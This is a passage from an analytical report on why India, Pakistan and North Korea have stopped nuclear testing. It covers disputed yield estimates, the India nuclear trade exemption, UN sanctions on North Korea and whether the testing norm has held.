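In the consultations, the two governments would have to consider whether India had tested because its security environment had changed or in response to another state's test. India could therefore readily defend a test that followed a Chinese one, though the Hyde Act does not distinguish between reasons for testing.

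American suppliers also matter less than the table implies. By 2025 no American company had built a reactor in India under the agreement. India was buying uranium from countries such as Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada, and reactors from Russia. *Responsibility Over Rivalry*, an article by Sahar Khan and Haleema Saadia for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, points out that every member of the suppliers' group kept the right to suspend cooperation. It is less certain that they would use it. Russia and France, both major nuclear exporters, declined to impose economic penalties on India in 1998. The 2008 agreement also commits the United States to support an Indian reserve of reactor fuel, and a large enough reserve would let India hold out for years after a cutoff.

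### Whether India's hydrogen bomb worked

India has a technical reason to test that Pakistan lacks, because its hydrogen bomb of 11 May 1998 may have failed. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion, the trigger, sets off a second stage in which hydrogen fuses and releases much more energy. Chidambaram told reporters that the bomb's total yield was 45 kilotons, slightly above the 43 in the official statement. He also said the trigger's yield was equivalent to that of the separate fission device, which India put at 12 kilotons. The second stage must have produced about 30 kilotons if these figures are right.

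Foreign estimates put the combined yield of all the explosions of 11 May at 9 to 25 kilotons. If the trigger and the separate fission device each yielded 12 kilotons, as India said, that leaves at most 1 kiloton for the second stage. Either the second stage produced very little, or the fission explosions were also smaller than announced, or the seismologists were wrong about the rock at Pokhran, as India's scientists maintain.

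Some of the doubters are Indian, including K. Santhanam, who had coordinated preparations at the test site for India's defence research organisation. In 2009 he said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its design. He pointed out that the fission device had left a crater, while the equipment above the supposedly much larger hydrogen bomb had survived. Critics usually put the hydrogen bomb's yield at 20 to 25 kilotons, according to Khan and Saadia. If the trigger accounted for 12 of those, the second stage would have produced 8 to 13 kilotons, less than half of what India claimed for it.

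Chidambaram has always defended the test. In 1998 he said the yield was small for a hydrogen bomb because the village of Khetolai was about five kilometres away. This explains why India chose a modest yield, but it doesn't show whether the bomb reached it. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, reports that he has countered the critics with technical evidence. The strategist Manpreet Sethi considers a definitive conclusion almost impossible. Bharat Karnad, the best-known Indian advocate of further testing, argues that India cannot reliably correct or modify the designs it has tested.

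Whether a failed hydrogen bomb would matter depends on what India wants its weapons to do. Krepon, an American arms control specialist, cites two influential Indian strategists who saw no need for hydrogen bombs. K. Subrahmanyam thought lower yields would suffice for weapons of such limited use, and K. Sundarji, a former army chief, argued that India did not need very large yields to make up for inaccurate missiles. A government that agreed with them could accept the failure without feeling pressure to test again.

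The dispute also helps explain India's refusal to sign the CTBT. Krepon lists "less than perfect nuclear test results" among the obstacles to signing, alongside the lack of a domestic consensus. Under a moratorium, the government can avoid deciding who is right about the hydrogen bomb while keeping the option to test again and find out, which it would give up by signing.

### Which explanation fits

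The simplest explanation is that both countries learned enough from their 1998 tests, though they would have had to do so from remarkably few explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The Risks of Further Nuclear Testing in South Asia* called it a puzzle that two governments that wanted convincing deterrents were content with five or six tests each, from which they may have gained little of military value.

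Both countries have kept building weapons without further tests. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's stockpile grew from 180 warheads in 2025 to about 190 in January 2026, and judged for the first time that India may have deployed about a dozen of them (The Week, *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time*, 2026). Simple fission weapons evidently meet much of the demand on both sides. Khan and Saadia argue that Pakistan's strategy depends on deploying weapons and signalling its readiness to use them, which further explosions would do little to help. This explanation is incomplete for India, because it doesn't account for why the people who think the country's hydrogen bomb failed have lost the argument over testing for so long.

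Fear of sanctions is a weak explanation for India's restraint, because the 1998 sanctions barely hurt it. Pakistan has more to fear, since it still relies on IMF loans. But it was close to a financial crisis in 1998 and tested anyway. South Asian Voices expects that an Indian test could again outweigh Pakistan's economic worries.

The nuclear trade gives India a more substantial reason to hold back, but it can explain at most why India's restraint continued after 2008, as the doubts about its hydrogen bomb became public. India had already kept its moratorium for seven years before the joint statement and ten before the exemption. Pakistan has gone without testing for just as long, and it has never had a comparable agreement.

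Each state may also be waiting for the other to test first. This explanation fits Pakistan well. In November 2025, a senior Pakistani security official, quoted by CBS News and then by The Wire, said that Pakistan had not been the first to test and would not be the first to resume. India also has a reason to wait, since its own test would probably free Pakistan to test and gather new data too, but India accepted that disadvantage in 1998.

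India seems to pay more attention to the larger powers. South Asian Voices argues that the worldwide pause in testing restrains a latent pressure within India to test, and that India would probably give in to it if America or China tested. *Testing in the 21st Century*, from the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bangalore, likewise expects that India would feel compelled to test if China did.

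The evidence suggests that Pakistan has refrained mainly because India has. India probably stopped at first because it could do without more tests. Since 2008, it has had another reason to refrain, because it could lose trade and standing by testing again.

The case that India and Pakistan are complying with the norm is weaker. The Strategist, which credits the norm's moral authority for India's moratorium, also calls the CTBT "a toxic four-letter word in India to this day". India regularly abstains on General Assembly resolutions calling for a complete test ban, as Pakistan's foreign ministry complained in a statement carried by APP's *Pakistan rejects India's misrepresentation on nuclear issue, highlights alarming security lapses*. Pakistan votes for these resolutions. India would have less reason to protect its freedom to test if it regarded itself as bound by the norm.

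But the norm can still affect a government that doesn't feel bound by it. Suppliers made restraint a condition of India's exemption because they regarded another test as unacceptable. India also values its reputation as a responsible nuclear power, and a test would damage that reputation only because other governments object to testing. If they stopped objecting, the bargain would do much less to discourage India from testing.

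### Whether the trade agreement rewarded defection

Countries that joined the NPT gave up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. India got that access in 2008 through an exemption that let it keep its weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the exemption, even though the main exporters had founded the group in response to India's first nuclear explosion. CISS complains that India received preferential treatment despite ignoring Pakistan's proposals for restraint.

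Some Indian writers also trace the agreement to the tests, but approvingly. Oak (2026), in *Atal Bihari Vajpayee's Views on India's Nuclear Quest*, credits Vajpayee with turning the difficulties that followed the tests, including American sanctions, into an opportunity to improve relations with Washington, which led to the nuclear agreement. On this account, the tests started the process that ended in India's acceptance.

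Defenders of the agreement reply that nobody could undo India's earlier tests, but other states could still influence whether it tested again. They argue that nuclear trade gave India something to lose if it did. South Asian Voices reports that arguments about the diplomatic consequences have usually ended talk of testing in India. If so, the agreement has done some of what its defenders hoped.

A weakness in the reply is that a close partner may expect forgiveness. The same article suggests that the goodwill India has earned could make it more comfortable about testing, and notes that Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who had advised the Bush administration on India, has advocated American support if India does test. The more Washington needs India against China, the less believable its threat to stop the trade becomes. The Hyde Act makes part of the penalty hard to avoid, but Congress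 could amend it, as it did with the sanctions of 1998.

Few other states could expect the exemption that India received from the suppliers' conditions. India waited ten years for it, and by then was a large market that Washington wanted as a partner against China. Pakistan tested in the same month as India, declared a moratorium two weeks later, and received no exemption. To expect an exemption, a government planning its first test would have to believe that it resembled India rather than Pakistan. The damage to the norm's fairness is harder to limit, because states that had followed the rules could see that the suppliers' conditions were negotiable for a sufficiently important country.

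### Where the two governments stand in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and soon afterwards alleged that Pakistan was among those testing. His energy secretary then said the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied on 7 November that Pakistan's last tests were in May 1998, and called the country's position on testing well established and consistent (Business Recorder, *Pakistan rejects India's 'misrepresentation' of US remarks on nuclear testing*, 2025). In October 2026 Pakistan's UN ambassador said the country did not seek an arms race but would maintain the defences it needed (Dunya News, *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks*, 2026).

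Trump's announcement revived the Indian debate. Many Indian strategists saw a possible American test as an opportunity for India to verify its own designs, according to South Asian Voices (2025). The Week's *India's nuclear crossroads* (2025) argued that India did not need to test now but should have the technical groundwork ready in case it had to.

The Indian government has kept its moratorium. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament speaking for India at the United Nations, said that India remained committed to this "voluntary" and "unilateral" moratorium. IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026) reports that he also offered to make two other Indian policies legally binding: not using nuclear weapons first, and not using them against states that have none. In 1998 Vajpayee had offered to make the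 moratorium legally binding.

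## North Korea's six tests and the Security Council's response

The Security Council imposed no penalties on India or Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998. When North Korea held its first test eight years later, the Council ordered sanctions within five days, and it ordered more after each of the next five tests. By the end of 2017 it had banned almost everything North Korea exported. North Korea kept its weapons, but it has not tested one since September 2017.

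North Korea also had a weaker legal case than India and Pakistan. It had joined the NPT in 1985, and many governments never accepted that its withdrawal in 2003 was lawful. According to Horschig, its foreign ministry hinted in October 2003 at a test and announced on 3 October 2006 that it would conduct one. The Council urged it not to go ahead, but it carried out its first test on 9 October. Two days later the ministry called the test "entirely attributable to the U.S. nuclear threat, sanctions, and pressure". Like Pakistan in 1998, it pleaded necessity and claimed no general right to test.

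### What North Korea tested

| Test | Estimated yield (kilotons) | North Korea's claim | How outsiders detected it | Resolution that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.5 to 2 | A successful nuclear test | More than 20 seismic stations; radioactive xenon in Canada | 1718, after 5 days |
| 25 May 2009 | 2 to 7 | Solved problems in raising explosive power | More than 60 seismic stations; no xenon | 1874, after 18 days |
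| 12 February 2013 | 6 to 14 | A smaller, lighter and more powerful device | 94 seismic and 2 infrasound stations; xenon in Japan and Russia | 2094, after 23 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 6 to 14 | A hydrogen bomb | Seismic stations; no xenon | 2270, after 56 days |
| 9 September 2016 | 10 to 25 | A standard warhead for ballistic missiles | Seismic stations; no xenon | 2321, after 82 days |
| 3 September 2017 | 50 to 1,000, mostly 100 to 250 | A hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile | More than 100 stations; xenon findings ambiguous | 2375, after 8 days |

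North Korea does not publish yields, so all of these figures are outside estimates. The lowest figures for the last four tests come from the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020). Other published estimates for the 2013 and 2016 tests are up to about twice as high.

Yield estimates vary most for the 2017 test. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* reports that agencies measured its magnitude at between 5.7 and 6.3. By the relation that India's scientists used for Pokhran, that range means roughly a sixfold difference in yield. South Korea's estimate of 50 kilotons, which corresponds to the lowest magnitude, is the smallest but still more than three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American government estimated 140 kilotons and the Norwegian government 120. Japan raised its estimate from 70 to 120 and then to 160 within three days of the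 test, The Japan Times (2017) reported. A later seismic study, described in AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), estimated about 250.

The first test fell far short of its expected yield. North Korea had told China to expect 4 kilotons, according to Physics Today's *What we know about North Korea's nuclear tests* (2009), but South Korean and French geologists soon put the yield at 0.5 to 0.8 kilotons, and many observers called it a dud. Open Nuclear Network's *Backgrounder* gives a more favorable assessment. Other nuclear powers had started with explosions of around 20 kilotons, so a target of only 4 suggests that North Korea was already trying to build a weapon compact enough for a missile. A quarter of the intended yield would then be a partial success. Either way, North Korea had an obvious technical reason to test again.

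The January 2016 explosion was too small for a typical hydrogen bomb. Open Nuclear Network thinks it may have been a boosted weapon, in which a little fusion fuel inside a hollow core makes the fission explosion more efficient. 38 North's *Revisiting North Korea's Nuclear Tests* (2026) reports that experts still disagree about whether North Korea has mastered boosting. It accepts that the 2017 device used boosting, mainly because North Korea's own statements suggest so. Most commentators found North Korea's claim that the 2017 device was a hydrogen bomb plausible. But Fedchenko points out that the only direct public evidence is seismic, and seismic waves show the size of an explosion but not the type of bomb. A large explosion doesn't require a hydrogen bomb, since the United States got about 500 kilotons from fission alone in 1952.

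The tests were easy to detect. In 2006 the monitoring network was only 60% complete and still recorded an explosion of about a kiloton, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, picked up xenon-133, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. By then the Council had imposed sanctions. After three of the later tests nobody reported radioactive traces, and governments relied on the seismic record, the location and North Korea's own announcements. As in 1998, the testing government wanted credit for its tests, and its announcements removed most of the doubt.

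### How the sanctions grew

This time the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its orders bound every member. In Resolution 1718 it demanded that North Korea not test again, and it later repeated and strengthened that demand. North Korea has therefore had a legal duty not to test since 2006, whatever treaties it joins or leaves. The Council has never placed India or Pakistan under a comparable duty backed by sanctions.

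| Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, on nuclear and missile goods and on luxury goods for North Korea; asset freezes and travel bans for people and organisations the UN names |
| 1874 (June 2009) | A ban on nearly all arms trade; wider cargo inspections; a panel of experts to investigate violations |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Limits on banking and on moving large amounts of cash |
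| 2270 (March 2016) | Inspection of all cargo; bans on exports of gold and rare earths; a ban on coal and iron exports, with a large exemption |
| 2321 (November 2016) | A yearly cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2375 (September 2017) | A ban on textile exports; caps on oil supplies; an end to most new permits for North Koreans to work abroad |

For the first ten years, the sanctions covered the weapons programme and luxury goods for the ruling elite, so Chinese companies could legally keep buying coal, North Korea's largest export. The Council banned coal purchases in Resolution 2270, except for "livelihood purposes", meaning trade that did not fund weapons. Customs officers could not easily check how North Korea spent the money, and China's imports of North Korean coal rose to about 22.5 million tonnes in 2016. In Resolution 2321 the Council replaced the exemption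 with a cap of 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever came first, which is the kind of adjustment Smetana and O'Mahoney describe.

The Council also adopted sanctions over missile and satellite launches, and some of them were harsher than the measures that followed nuclear tests:

- In January 2013, after a satellite launch, Resolution 2087 added names to the sanctions list. Resolution 2356 did the same in June 2017 after a series of missile launches.
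- In August 2017, after two tests of a missile with intercontinental range, Resolution 2371 banned all exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood.
- In December 2017, after another such test, Resolution 2397 cut the limit on refined oil from 2 million barrels a year to 500,000, banned most remaining exports, and told governments to send North Korean workers home within two years.

The overall severity of the sanctions is therefore a poor measure of how strongly states objected to nuclear testing. The complete ban on coal exports, the tightest limit on oil and the order to send North Korean workers home all followed missile launches. Even Resolution 2270 was partly a response to a satellite launch in February 2016. Governments cared about the missiles because they could carry nuclear warheads, but a state can violate the testing norm without owning any missiles. If North Korea had done so, its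 punishment would probably have been lighter.

### What the sanctions did to North Korea's trade

KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimates North Korea's trade from its partners' records. The figures leave out trade with South Korea and most smuggling.

| Year | Exports | Total trade |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.82 billion | $6.55 billion |
| 2017 | $1.77 billion | $5.55 billion |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.84 billion |
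| 2021 | $0.08 billion | $0.71 billion |
| 2023 | $0.33 billion | $2.77 billion |

North Korea's exports fell by 91% between 2016 and 2018. China accounted for more than nine-tenths of the country's trade, so most of the fall depended on Chinese customs officers enforcing the Council's sanctions. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4% in 2018. By contrast, the sanctions of 1998 barely slowed India's economy, and even Pakistan's kept growing.

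Imports fell much less than exports, and North Korea ran a recorded trade deficit of more than $2 billion in 2018. It must have covered the deficit from savings or from income that customs records don't show. The UN's experts reported coal and oil being transferred between ships at sea, and in 2024 they were investigating suspected cyber thefts worth about $3 billion over seven years.

The figure for 2021 has a different cause. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and by 2021 its trade was a quarter of its 2018 level. This self-imposed fall was steeper than the one between 2016 and 2018. A leadership willing to put its population through this was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons to regain coal and textile exports.

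The sanctions also cost other countries money, which makes their condemnation more convincing than a vote alone. China gave up a cheap, nearby source of coal. In February 2016, though no UN resolution required it, South Korea shut the Kaesong industrial park, just north of the border, where about 120 South Korean companies employed more than 50,000 North Koreans.

### Why China and Russia voted for sanctions

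All the sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2017 passed unanimously, although China is North Korea's only long-standing treaty ally and Russia had refused to punish India in 1998. Both countries had reasons to object to a nuclear-armed North Korea. They were recognised nuclear powers, and a North Korean bomb gave Japan and South Korea a reason to want their own. Horschig writes that the tests also shook Chinese border towns, where schools and offices evacuated and people worried about radiation.

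Voting for a resolution also gave China and Russia control over its contents. In 2006 they made sure Resolution 1718 relied on Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force. In 2009, according to Horschig, China sought a resolution that would avoid the risk of military conflict, while Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, wanted a strong response but warned against unreasonable sanctions. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo and an asset freeze on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The final text capped oil supplies instead and did not freeze Kim's assets.

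By then the alternatives to a resolution looked worse to China. President Trump was threatening North Korea with "fire and fury", and the US Treasury had begun to penalise Chinese companies and a Chinese bank for dealing with it. By agreeing to UN sanctions, China could hope to prevent a war on its border and more American penalties against its firms. This motive fits the timing of the harshest measures better than a growing Chinese attachment to the testing norm would.

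There is some evidence that states supported the norm itself. On 15 September 2016, six days after the fifth test, all five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed their moratoria on testing. A week later the Council adopted Resolution 2310, which called on every state to refrain from testing and urged those outside the CTBT to join. Fourteen members voted for it and Egypt abstained. But supporters had planned the resolution for the treaty's twentieth anniversary, so they would probably have proposed it even if North Korea had not tested.

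### The end of the expert panel

The agreement among the five permanent members broke down in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and in May Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to tighten sanctions after a series of North Korean missile launches. It was the first veto of a sanctions resolution on the country. In 2023 North Korea began sending Russia large quantities of artillery shells, which the Council's arms embargo forbids, and the expert panel began to investigate.

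On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The panel had been gathering evidence against Russia, and the veto ended that work. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation in Korea and should have an end date. China had also called for easing them, and there is a case for reviewing sanctions that have failed to achieve their purpose.

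Russia could not have ended the sanctions in the same way, because they have no expiry date. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States can veto. The panel's mandate, by contrast, expired after about a year unless the Council renewed it, so Russia could end the panel by vetoing a renewal. The sanctions are still in force and a committee of the Council still formally oversees them, but no UN experts have investigated compliance since April 2024.

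In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026) lists the members as South Korea, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The team can publish evidence, and Russia cannot use its veto to end it. Unlike the old panel, it has no Chinese or Russian experts and does not report with the authority of the UN, so governments can dismiss its findings as the opinion of the United States and its allies.

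The loss of the panel does not make a nuclear test easier to hide, because the CTBTO's monitoring does not depend on the Council. But the Council would probably find it much harder to agree on a penalty for one. In September 2024 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the denuclearisation of North Korea a closed issue, so Russia seems to have accepted that North Korea has nuclear weapons. Russia has not endorsed further tests, and North Korea has not carried out another, so Russia has not had to decide whether to oppose one.

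### Why testing stopped after 2017

On 20 April 2018 North Korea's ruling party announced that it would stop nuclear tests and intercontinental missile launches and close its test site at Punggye-ri, in the northeast. It described the halt as part of the worldwide effort to end nuclear testing. In May North Korea blew up tunnel entrances at the site in front of foreign journalists but did not invite inspectors.

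The party's stated reason was that its weapons technology was already sufficient. In a statement quoted by Open Nuclear Network, the party declared that "we have realized nuclear weaponization" and had made weapons "smaller and lighter". Open Nuclear Network assesses that the first two tests showed that a fairly compact device worked, the next three got more yield from less weight, and the sixth was a two-stage hydrogen bomb. In *Recent Missile & Nuclear Development of North Korea* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Defense also judges that North Korea can already make warheads small enough for ballistic missiles.

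Six tests still leave considerable doubt about the weapons, however. North Korea has tested at most one full-scale hydrogen bomb, and only underground. Fedchenko cites the view that a 100-kiloton device of any size and weight is easier to build than a miniature warhead of 10 to 20 kilotons. North Korea may not have tested the small warheads for short-range weapons that it has displayed since 2017. Its scientists could probably learn something from a seventh test, even if its leaders already trust the weapons enough to threaten people with them.

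The timing of the announcement is consistent with a diplomatic motive. Trump had agreed in March 2018 to meet Kim, and the announcement came a week before Kim's summit with South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in. The pause gave the talks a good start and required little of North Korea, which had not tested a nuclear weapon for seven months. But the pause on nuclear tests continued after the talks failed at Hanoi in February 2019. Around New Year 2020, Kim said that North Korea no longer had grounds to be bound by its promise. In January 2022 the party's leadership ordered officials to consider resuming suspended activities, and that March North Korea launched an intercontinental ballistic missile.

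North Korea therefore resumed missile tests but not nuclear tests, although it had promised to stop both. Diplomacy can explain why both stopped, but not why only missile tests resumed. Technical sufficiency explains the difference fairly well. Engineers have to fly a new missile to find out whether it works, and North Korea kept developing new ones, but it can make more copies of a tested warhead without exploding any.

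Chinese pressure could also explain why North Korea has not carried out a seventh test. China vetoed new sanctions over missile launches in 2022, so North Korea had reason to think it could launch missiles without being punished. China's response to a recent missile test was also mild. China Radio International (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry noted North Korea's complaints about American, South Korean and Japanese military activity and hoped the parties would address the root causes of the problem. A nuclear test would be more dangerous for China, because it would shake Chinese towns and strengthen the case for South Korea and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. But China objected to the earlier tests too, and North Korea carried out five more after the first. If Chinese pressure works now, something must have made it more effective. Tighter enforcement of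 sanctions in 2017 and 2018 may have done so, but North Korea has since gained another supplier and protector in Russia, which should have made it less afraid of Beijing.

The condition of the test site could have been another reason to stop. The 2017 explosion lowered the peak of Mount Mantap, under which North Korea had conducted its tests, and moved about 35 hectares of its flank by several metres. The American and Chinese governments reportedly concluded that a cavity or tunnels had collapsed. Seismic activity at the mountain has increased markedly since the last test, according to *North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain into an earthquake hot spot* (Metcalfe, 2026). *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (Jung, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that used 17 years of seismic data and found that the tests had reactivated faults under the mountain and set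 off more than 1,000 earthquakes, the strongest of magnitude 3.4. The researchers warned that a much larger one was possible.

The damage makes another very large explosion in the same place risky, but probably does not rule out a small one elsewhere at the site. Punggye-ri has tunnels that North Korea has never used for a test. In 2022 workers dug a new entrance to one of them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the UN system, reported that the site had reopened. That October South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that preparations for a seventh test were complete. More than four years later North Korea has not carried out that test, and a lack of usable tunnels is probably not the reason.

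The best supported of these explanations is that North Korea had no further technical need to test, which is the reason it gave and is consistent with its missile launches. This explanation does not require any respect for the norm. Chinese pressure may also contribute. If so, the norm could be working indirectly, because a test does more harm to China's interests when the rest of the world regards it as an outrage. Nobody outside the two governments has shown how much China has said about a seventh test, or what it has threatened.

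### North Korea's position in late 2026

North Korea does not promise to refrain from nuclear testing. On 24 September 2026 its foreign ministry rejected an international statement that urged it to halt nuclear tests, calling the statement "a grave political provocation against our state", according to APA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026). The country had not tested for nine years, so agreeing would not have changed what it was doing. Refusing kept the option of testing open and avoided suggesting that other governments may tell North Korea what to do with its weapons.

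A few days later, in a memorandum reported by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, the same ministry accused the United States of playing up other countries' alleged nuclear tests as an excuse to resume its own. The accusation makes sense only if a government should need an excuse to resume testing. North Korea was therefore using the norm against the United States while refusing to accept it for itself. Even if North Korea was indifferent to the norm and chose the argument only to persuade others, it still expected them to care about the norm.

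North Korea's claims about possessing nuclear weapons go further. On 28 September its vice foreign minister, Kim Son-gyong, told the UN General Assembly that the country's status as a nuclear weapons state had been "permanently fixed" (*Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, The Korea Times, 2026). When the G7 governments called for denuclearisation in November, the foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, defended nuclear weapons as a "constitutional right" and accused the United States and its allies of a double standard (*North Korean FM slams G7 nations' call for denuclearisation*, Prokerala, 2026). Neither official claimed a general right to test nuclear weapons.

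Both sides continue to make much the same arguments about sanctions. On 28 October the eleven countries of the monitoring team and the European Union urged all UN members, especially the Council's permanent members, to enforce the resolutions fully. They also welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions on North Korea's cyber operations and overseas workers. North Korea replied that the United States and its partners lacked the courage to admit their "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

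Meanwhile, North Korea is making more material for bombs. On 18 November Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, confirmed that it had expanded an older uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). Satellite images then showed work starting on a large new building beside the reactor there, which Zwirko links to Kim's call for more "nuclear materials" (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, 3 December). By then North Korea had still not carried out a seventh test, and the construction at Yongbyon does not require one. An event ban allows North Korea to enlarge its arsenal without testing, as India and Pakistan have done.

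### Harsher punishment than in South Asia, and a similar result

Individual governments imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan and lifted most of them within three years. North Korea has been under UN-wide sanctions for twenty years. At first sight, the difference in severity seems not to have mattered, because all three countries have kept their weapons and stayed out of the CTBT, and none has tested since finishing its own series.

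North Korea tested five more times after its first sanctions, while India and Pakistan stopped within weeks of theirs. But this is weak evidence that sanctions provoke defiance. North Korea's first device largely failed and its early ones were small, so it had more left to learn. The penalties also grew because it kept testing, so harsh sanctions would accompany repeated tests even if the sanctions had no effect.

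The record since 2022 counts against the view that severe sanctions stopped North Korea's tests. A supporter of that view could point out that sanctions were fairly light until 2016, and that North Korea stopped testing within months of losing most of its exports. Governments imposed severe sanctions only at the very end, so the earlier tests don't show that such sanctions fail. But since 2022 Russia and China have blocked new penalties, Russia has openly traded forbidden goods with North Korea, and the expert panel has ceased to exist. If fear of sanctions had been the main thing preventing a test, one should have become much more likely, yet North Korea has not tested.

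The sanctions did evidently hurt North Korea enough to make it want to bargain. At Hanoi in 2019, Kim asked Trump to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017, and offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon in return. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, told reporters afterwards that it had also been willing to promise in writing to end nuclear and long-range missile tests permanently. Vajpayee had made a similar offer for India in 1998.

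The United States turned Kim down because it wanted much more than Yongbyon and a promise about tests. It had good reasons to be wary, since North Korea had left the NPT and later broke its promise about missiles. Lifting most of the sanctions would also have given up the main source of pressure on its arsenal. But the refusal meant that North Korea gained nothing lasting by stopping its tests. The Council had tied the same sanctions to testing, missiles and possession, so North Korea remained under all of them when it stopped testing but kept its weapons. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, opened trade with India in 2008 even though it kept its weapons. India could lose that trade if it tests again, whereas North Korea would mainly risk the patience of China and Russia.

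## Whether the violations spread to other states

If the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests had weakened the testing norm, the most obvious damage would be contagion, meaning that one state's defection makes another's more likely. The case that event bans survive second-tier defections runs as follows:

1. If a test by a second-tier state weakened the norm, other states would begin to test.
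2. Since 1996 only three states have openly tested, and none has since September 2017.
3. The norm therefore held.

The violations did not spread beyond India, Pakistan and North Korea, but India's 1998 tests clearly prompted Pakistan's. Pakistan tested 17 days later and gave India's tests as its reason. It had the strongest motive of any state to follow India, and it had a device ready. North Korea's tests are harder to connect to either country's. North Korea had begun its nuclear programme long before 1998 and blamed the United States for its tests. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's network did sell it enrichment technology, but that would have helped North Korea build bombs however strong the norm was.

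North Korea was the only new state to test a nuclear weapon in the 28 years after May 1998. Whether that is a good result depends on how many other states could have tested and wanted to. Counting new testers may also miss damage to the norm, because a norm can weaken without another state testing.

### How many states could have followed

Nearly all of the 181 countries that the NPT already barred from testing in 1998 had no nuclear device to test. Denmark, for example, did not test after India did, but this is not evidence of how strong the norm against testing was.

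That leaves the five recognised nuclear powers, Israel, and the few NPT members that had sought weapons in secret. In the 1990s the main suspects were North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Libya. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, Libya gave its programme up in 2003, and Iran has never openly tested. North Korea did test, so the rate among these suspects is one in four, much higher than one in 181, though as far as outsiders know, none of the other three ever had a device ready.

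An NPT member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice, so the 181 were not bound forever. Bunn worried in 1999 that if the United States and India tested again, Iran might withdraw, and South Korea, Taiwan or even Japan might reconsider giving up nuclear weapons. The United States and India did not test again, and none of the four governments he named has openly built a bomb since. American protection is a likely reason in Asia, along with the fear of sanctions that Miller describes, and neither has much to do with testing.

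Violations may also take a long time to spread. Pakistan's first open test came 24 years after India's 1974 explosion, so nine years without a test since North Korea's last one are not enough to rule out a delayed response. South Korea is the country to watch, because polls there have repeatedly found that most people want the country to have its own nuclear weapons. Horschig expects Iran would probably want to test if it ever built a weapon.

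The objection reduces the number of states whose restraint is evidence about the norm from nearly two hundred to fewer than ten, but it doesn't show that the norm failed. Most of the remaining states are nuclear powers that had stopped testing before India began.

### Whether the nuclear powers had a reason to test

The five recognised nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests, and most of them had little left to learn from another test. The United States has spent billions of dollars on supercomputers and other facilities for checking its warheads, and Horschig reports that it now checks them more effectively than ever. Russia's weapons scientists can maintain their arsenal without full-scale explosions. France has dismantled its test facilities, and Britain works with France and the United States to keep its warheads reliable. In April 2025 Brandon Williams, Trump's nominee to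 run the American weapons laboratories, told senators that he "would not advise testing".

China fits this explanation least well. It has tested far less often than the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal quickly. Horschig thinks tests could help it prove new warhead designs, including ones for hypersonic weapons and multiple-warhead missiles. China may need new tests less than its test count suggests if, as a congressional inquiry alleged in 1999, it obtained American design secrets.

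Resuming testing is also expensive and slow. A 2003 study by Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a single underground test would cost about $132 million or more. American plans allow 6 to 10 months to prepare a simple test, 24 to 36 months for one with full instruments, and 60 months for one meant to develop a new capability. An American test within a year of the president's order would therefore produce limited data, and its main purpose would probably be political.

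Low demand is a good rival explanation for the absence of tests, but the norm itself helped to lower demand. The United States built up its simulation programme in the 1990s because it had stopped testing and expected the pause to last. France used its final tests in 1995 and 1996 partly to gather data for simulations. Governments invested in substitutes because a ban was coming, and the substitutes reduced their need to break it.

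### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Low demand and a strong norm would both explain years without tests, but they lead to different predictions when a government finds a use for a test. If only low demand had been holding the government back, it should go ahead and test. If it respects the norm, or fears the reaction of states that do, it should give up the new weapon design or pay for a more expensive substitute.

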